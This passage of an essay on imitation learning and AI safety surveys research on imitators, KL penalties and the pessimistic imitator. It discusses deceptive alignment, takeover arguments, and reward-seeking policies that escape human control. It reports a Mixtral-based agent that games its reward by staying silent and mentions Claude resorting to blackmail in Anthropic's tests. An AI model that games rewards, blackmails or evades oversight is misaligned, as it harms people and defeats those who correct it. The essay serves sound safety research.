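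The same kind of connection could help the imitator that mixed strict and lenient answers about privacy and honesty. A model that had already learned from other text that people's attitudes to the two go together might reproduce the real combinations, even if it were then trained only on anonymous single answers. But it would apply a connection just as readily when its earlier training text was misleading. For instance, if it associated bluntness with cruelty, it would add cruelty when imitating people who are blunt but kind.

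Such connections can also persist after attempts to remove them. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tried three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing in harmless data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. The models then did well on general tests but were still misaligned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

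## Arguments about very capable imitators of humans

An AI that predicted what its user would do in each situation, and then did exactly that, wouldn't plot to take over the world unless the user would. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, examines this proposal in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. The AI could do more than a person can alone, because it could imitate a person who has other AIs to help. Christiano still rejects the simple version, because a machine that is better than people at many things may be unable to match them at others.

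### A robot that learns to fail

In Christiano's example, a person trying to stack some blocks succeeds in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. A robot can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Most people would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, even though the person never does. Christiano points out that by many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

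We can check this by comparing a robot that always fails with one that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails the rest. For the first row, we assume each robot makes a fast stack once in a million attempts, because forward KL would otherwise be infinite for both. For the fourth row, we assume each run lasts 100 seconds and a failure also takes 3 seconds.

| What the measure compares | Always fails | Usually stacks slowly |
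|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts, forward KL | 12.93 | 13.08 |
| Whole attempts, Jensen-Shannon | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| Whole attempts, reverse KL | 3.00 | Infinite |
| Share of time the blocks are unfinished, stacked or collapsed, reverse KL | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| Share of attempts that succeed (person: 95%) | 0% | 95% |

The robot that always fails does better than the useful robot on the first three measures, because they treat a slow success as entirely different from a fast one, but it does worse on the last two. Christiano's argument therefore depends heavily on which statistic is matched, and matching state visits or a feature average can avoid his conclusion. Those two statistics avoid it here only because they leave out speed, which happens not to matter much. If the robot could stack the blocks only by shoving someone's arm aside, it would do better by shoving on a measure that left out the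 arm.

*Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016) proposes similarity measures that emphasise chosen aspects of behaviour, including a form of inverse reinforcement learning. jessicat says it is unclear whether these measures are safe, because an AI that departs from the human way of doing a task may be acting dangerously.

Christiano responds by having the AI maximise something instead of matching human behaviour. The AI could infer what outcomes the person wants and pursue them, or it could choose actions that a rater would score highly as reproductions of the intended behaviour. An inferred reward may omit something important, like the arm. A rater can be fooled, and Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* warns that an AI may be able to manipulate people before it can imitate them. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the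 risk that a system will exploit the model that scores it is high for learned rewards and low to medium for imitation. The risks differ mostly because a system that maximises a score has an incentive to exploit any flaw in it.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* also describes a compromise, in which the person makes the task easier to imitate. As in GAIL, a discriminator is trained to distinguish the person's work from the AI's, but the person also tries to fool it, while always completing the task. With the blocks, the person would learn to stack slowly, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt. This works only for methods that both can use. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the robot learns neither. The approach also takes a lot of work from the person, who has to understand how the discriminator tells them apart.

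### Learning to plan better than a person

A different worry is that the imitator copies a person's planning but not the limits on it. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn to approximate the process behind human decisions, which involves planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the model may learn a planner whose goals differ from the person's and which seeks resources and other things that help with almost any goal.

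Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks only a month ahead when ordering stock. A planner with no time limit might be simpler to describe, but it could decide to take over the suppliers to prevent shortages decades from now.

Krueger is very uncertain how much this matters. Small mistakes in copying a person may be harmless, and designers could restrict the model to make such planners less likely. The worry depends on how accurately the model has learned the limits of human planning, not on whether training matches actions or visits.

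### The case that accurate imitation is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that pure imitation is unlikely to lead to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had that control. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator is likely to be a good one.

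Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger that a planner without human limits would fit the data badly. The shopkeeper's records contain thousands of occasions on which the shopkeeper ordered milk and such a planner would have done something more drastic. A model could fit the records by planning like a person in every recorded kind of situation and without human limits in other situations, but Cohen and Hutter consider this "curiously cumbersome". They expect an advanced learning algorithm to find the more accurate explanation if it is close to this one.

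This is a good reply for an imitator that has finished learning, but a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the restrictions people put on their plans, and training could stop in between. The cumbersome model also has a low but nonzero probability under this reply, which matters once another system starts to exploit the imitator.

Cohen and Hutter also answer four arguments that they draw from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano and Gwern Branwen:

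| How the danger would arise | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Good prediction requires a part that decides what to pay attention to. That part pursues accuracy as a goal, and takes over the world to get more of it. | Its choices have only ever affected a computation inside the machine. The simplest model of their effects leaves out the outside world, so it has no reason to try to change it. |
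| The imitator considers the possibility that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and copies the "mistakes" they insert to gain influence here. | A simpler explanation produces the same data without the beings. |
| The imitator comes to treat its text as the story of a superintelligence that destroys humanity, and continues the story. | A human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would really work. |
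| To imitate human reasoning about means and ends, the imitator must contain such reasoning, which then seeks power. | Working out a plan doesn't carry it out, and human reasoning is far less thorough than the kind that would seek total control. |

The reply about stories is convincing as an argument about extinction but less so about smaller harms. A human author can't devise a working plan to conquer the world, but can easily devise one for blackmail. Anthropic's researchers suspected that Claude had drawn on stories about AIs when it resorted to blackmail in their tests.

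The sixth argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a component with its own goal imitates people well during training so that training won't alter it, then pursues its goal after deployment. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019. Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect later rewards. A component that helps predict human actions doesn't need to represent itself as part of a world that continues after the current prediction.

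They also doubt that the component could protect itself. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training would tend to erode the component or reuse its capacity for something more useful. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't decisive, because it depends on how the network is built. If both parts share the same weights, the pressure to remove the component is less direct.

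### What people would do with more power

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew accepts the conclusion but not the main argument, because people may have failed to take control of humanity only because they couldn't. There are no recordings of anyone with that much power, so an imitator that acquired it would be far outside its training data. Matthew thinks imitators are probably safe because they won't be powerful enough, which is a much less useful kind of safety.

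The objection is right about control, but it is weaker against the claim that very few people would accept extinction, which would kill them and their families. Another commenter, Geoffrey, replies that some extremists do want mass death. A defender answers that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models, and that many people who call for fewer humans wouldn't kill anyone.

This part of the dispute is about the people being imitated, so a more accurate imitator wouldn't settle it. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use overwhelming power to kill on a large scale. If an imitator matched the whole population perfectly, and a million independent copies of it had that power, about 100 of them would use it that way. A designer might prefer to imitate a few carefully chosen people, or to leave out rare behaviour, and so deliberately give up an exact match to the population.

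### People keep learning

People also change as they learn, and an imitator may not be able to copy that. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a network like a language model that is trained to imitate another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random play and updates its weights over a million steps. The imitator's weights are then frozen, and it has to continue as the program would have. Byrnes argues that it can't, because reproducing the results of millions of weight updates would mean running a whole second learning algorithm inside a network with fixed weights.

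On this view, a language model might imitate a person called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but it couldn't imitate him spending years developing a new field. Longer prompts wouldn't help enough. Byrnes predicts that a model trained without linear algebra couldn't build on the subject after reading a textbook, because it would have to make sense of all the new concepts again at each token.

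Other commenters on the post disagree, arguing that a model can write down an explanation of what it has just worked out and read it when it produces the next token, so the results of one long computation can feed into another. Byrnes replies that those notes are more text the model doesn't understand. Nobody had run the linear-algebra experiment, and deployed models can't settle the question about pure imitation if reinforcement learning has also shaped them. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, so the argument is about what is practical.

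If Byrnes is right, the limitation applies whichever statistic the imitator is trained to match. The imitator can't represent the demonstrator's way of learning, so its designers have to add another process that keeps changing its weights. Cohen and Hutter's argument then covers only the imitator as it was before that process began. Suppose a coffee robot begins as a perfect copy of Flores and keeps learning from a reward for cups served per hour. It may gradually stop waiting for children to move their hands, since waiting slows it down. Continued training on fresh recordings of people would keep imitation as the goal, but the robot would learn each discovery only after a person had made it.

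This may soon matter in practice. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be satisfactorily solved in 2026. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a model that doesn't change.

### When another system exploits the imitator

When developers improve a language model with reinforcement learning, the trusted policy in the KL penalty is often the original model, which imitates human text. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the penalty may not keep the trained model close to human behaviour, even if the original is an excellent imitator.

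If people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%, the forward KL from people to the imitator is only 0.001. A system that always takes the action has a KL of 6.9 from the imitator, which a large reward could outweigh, but its KL from people is infinite. Two small divergences from the same imitator therefore don't guarantee that the system is close to people.

The main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every rule a computer program could follow. It gives each program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. The proof goes as follows:

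1. Take any program that describes how people behave.
2. Add instructions to behave the same way until some event happens for the first time, then pursue a given reward almost perfectly.
3. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the altered program starts with at least 2 to the power of −Δ times the weight of the original.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no data can change that ratio.
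5. When it happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least about that much probability. A system that switches to it therefore has a KL of at most Δ bits from the imitator.

The length Δ covers the reward, the event, a number needed in the search for a good policy, and a constant. It doesn't grow with the time the system spends pursuing the reward after the switch. If Δ were 20 bits (a real program would be longer), the imitator by itself would switch about one time in a million. A system trained on the reward could switch every time with a total penalty of 13.9 (in natural logarithms, as before).

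This is the cumbersome kind of model that Cohen and Hutter dismissed. They co-wrote both papers, and the conclusions are compatible. An imitator that acts on its predictions will rarely do something to which it assigns a tiny probability, but a system searching for reward can seek out that unlikely behaviour and make it the usual one.

New situations make this possible because past behaviour can't rule out a change that hasn't yet had a chance to occur. A new situation can be as ordinary as the first day of 2030, which is easy to describe but has never happened before. As data accumulates, more events stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

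The theorem shows that the penalty permits such policies, but it doesn't show that training will find them. It is also about an imitator that nobody can build. How bad the result would be depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues have in mind cases where a system can get nearly the maximum reward only by escaping human control.

The choice of divergence matters here too. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance is worse than KL because, under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward can become more probable, even when the trusted policy is perfect. The χ² divergence would be stricter than KL. If the imitator switches with probability 2⁻²⁰ and each divergence may be at most 1, a KL limit allows a system to switch about 9.5% of the time, whereas a χ² limit allows about 0.1%. But because χ² still measures distance from the imitator, it gives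 little protection if the imitator wrongly assigns a fairly high probability to a harmful action.

### The teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in the original version of Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student. The agent received more reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be more positive. They strictly limited the agent's total KL from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation, instead of applying a penalty.

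With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. The agent also switched to single line spacing to fit in more turns. It used much of its KL allowance to establish the silence, but Mixtral itself then predicted more silence, so each further empty turn used very little of the allowance. With a limit of 10, the agent did this less consistently. Another language model, asked which teacher was better, chose the original Mixtral over the agents 89% and 85% of the time.

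A KL of 10 corresponds roughly to picking out one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that 22,000 real conversations would include even one in which a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student, so the agent was probably further from people than from Mixtral. When they allowed longer conversations with the same total KL limit, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average KL per token is low.

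The experiment supports the claim that an imitator gives simple, inhuman behaviour too much probability and that reinforcement learning exploits this. The argument about more capable systems also depends on the highest-reward behaviour usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't test. Silence was an easy pattern to continue for reasons that had little to do with the reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

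As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over its hypotheses about the demonstrator, with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible enough and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

Suppose the coffee robot finds a child's hand on the mug for the first time, and three hypotheses about Flores remain:

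| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour | 60% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait | 30% | 40% | 90% | 30% |
| Move the mug | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ask Flores | – | – | – | 60% |

If any hypothesis on the list is correct, the robot never takes an action with a higher probability than Flores would. A system trained to stay within a given KL of this imitator therefore stays at least as close to Flores. If he would never pour, any finite KL limit rules out pouring. The designer can make it as likely as they wish that the correct hypothesis stays on the list, but this requires a longer list, so the hypotheses disagree more and the robot asks more questions.

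The questions become rarer with time. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an endless run. That would still allow the system to ask with probability 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 times in the first million steps. Even one question could come during an emergency, and someone has to be there to answer it. The system may also have to pass up useful actions that no person would have taken.

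Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that using several models together may be a step towards it. But they are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the pessimistic imitator as a way to limit what a hidden component with its own goals could do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control, its probability stays bounded with the imitator in control. The proof requires the true demonstrator to be among the imitator's hypotheses from the start. Byrnes expects that people learn in ways that none of a practical imitator's hypotheses can represent. If so, the guarantee doesn't apply.
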